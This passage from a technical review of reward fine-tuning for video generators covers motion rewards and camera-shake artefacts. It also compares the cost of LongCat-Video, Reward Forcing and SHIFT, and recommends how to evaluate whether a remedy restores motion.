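### Camera shake and unwanted movement

A generator can raise its dynamic degree score by shaking the camera or making a calm lake churn. The best-30% and first-frame rules don't encourage this because they don't reward movement. The other methods need a safeguard against it.

Motion rewards based on human judgements should discourage shake to some extent, since people tend to mark down unstable clips. LongCat-Video and Reward Forcing both use such rewards, but VideoReward's motion score doesn't depend on the prompt, so it can't reflect whether the prompt called for a churning lake. LongCat-Video's text reward might penalise that mismatch, but Reward Forcing uses only the motion score. Lu and colleagues warn that current video rewards can miss frame jitter, and the sharp fall in smoothness at their strongest setting may be an example.

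SHIFT's classifiers compare a video's movement with that of real footage. They should classify violent shaking as generated, but they may accept the ordinary wobble of a handheld camera because real videos contain it. The point tracks include both object and camera movement, and Ye and colleagues do not describe the prompt as an input to either classifier. If most of the real clips show vigorous action, a quiet scene could score poorly because it has little movement.

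Rewards computed from optical flow can correct for camera motion more directly. Pu and Kong's motion term subtracts the average flow. Choi and colleagues subtract the median in their image-to-video version and stop rewarding movement above a certain speed. These corrections still don't establish whether the prompt called for movement.

A simple test would use prompts that ask for stillness, such as a stone on a table filmed by a fixed camera. The remedy should leave these clips as still as the base model's while restoring movement in clips of running or dancing. If movement increased in both groups, that would suggest the generator has learned to add motion regardless of the prompt.

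### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Human labels | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Video's four rewards | HPSv3's existing labels, plus new ones for motion and text match | 500 updates with 256 clips each |
| First-frame reward | Only the image reward's existing labels | Decoding and scoring one frame per clip |
| SHIFT | None | 2.46 times as long per pass as ordinary fine-tuning |
| Reward Forcing | VideoReward's existing labels | 3 hours on 64 graphics cards, including the distillation itself |

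LongCat-Video's training required 128,000 generated clips. At the speed the *LongCat-Video Technical Report* gives for one graphics card, generating them all at the lower of the model's two resolutions would take more than 3,000 hours, not counting scoring or weight updates. Reward Forcing took about 190 hours in total, but with a generator a tenth of the size. SHIFT takes much less time than a GRPO method that Ye and colleagues tested on the same generator. That GRPO method took 19 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

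A developer who already uses an image reward could start with changes that require almost no extra work, such as using a generic prompt for quality and limiting which frames count toward the caption reward. If measurements show that movement still falls, adding a motion reward makes sense.

### What to measure before trusting a remedy

The most useful comparison has three versions of one generator: the base model, one trained on the image reward alone, and one trained on the image reward with the remedy. All three need the same prompts and guidance setting. The second version shows how much motion the image reward removes. The third shows how much the remedy restores and whether the frames still look better than the base model's. LongCat-Video comes closest to this design but doesn't report the numbers.

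Dynamic degree is a reasonable first measure if the test is large enough. With 128 clips per version and about half of them dynamic, chance can easily produce a difference of ten points. Detecting a change of five points would take about 800 clips per version, or fewer if each version starts from the same noise. The test should also measure average optical flow, because dynamic degree is coarse. If the remedy uses optical flow, a different kind of measure, such as point tracking, gives a more independent check.

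Coherence scores are best read alongside motion scores, and overall measures can mislead when used alone. In the SHIFT experiments, ordinary fine-tuning improved FVD from 395.87 to 322.81 but halved dynamic degree, so a developer who looked only at FVD would have chosen the version with much less motion.

Automatic scores can't establish whether the movement looks right, so the final check should be human judgements that weren't used to train any of the rewards. Raters could compare clips from the three versions in pairs and answer separate questions about how much motion there is, whether it looks natural, and whether it matches the prompt. If they were asked only about overall quality, sharper frames could mask a loss of motion, as may have happened in the first studies of image rewards.
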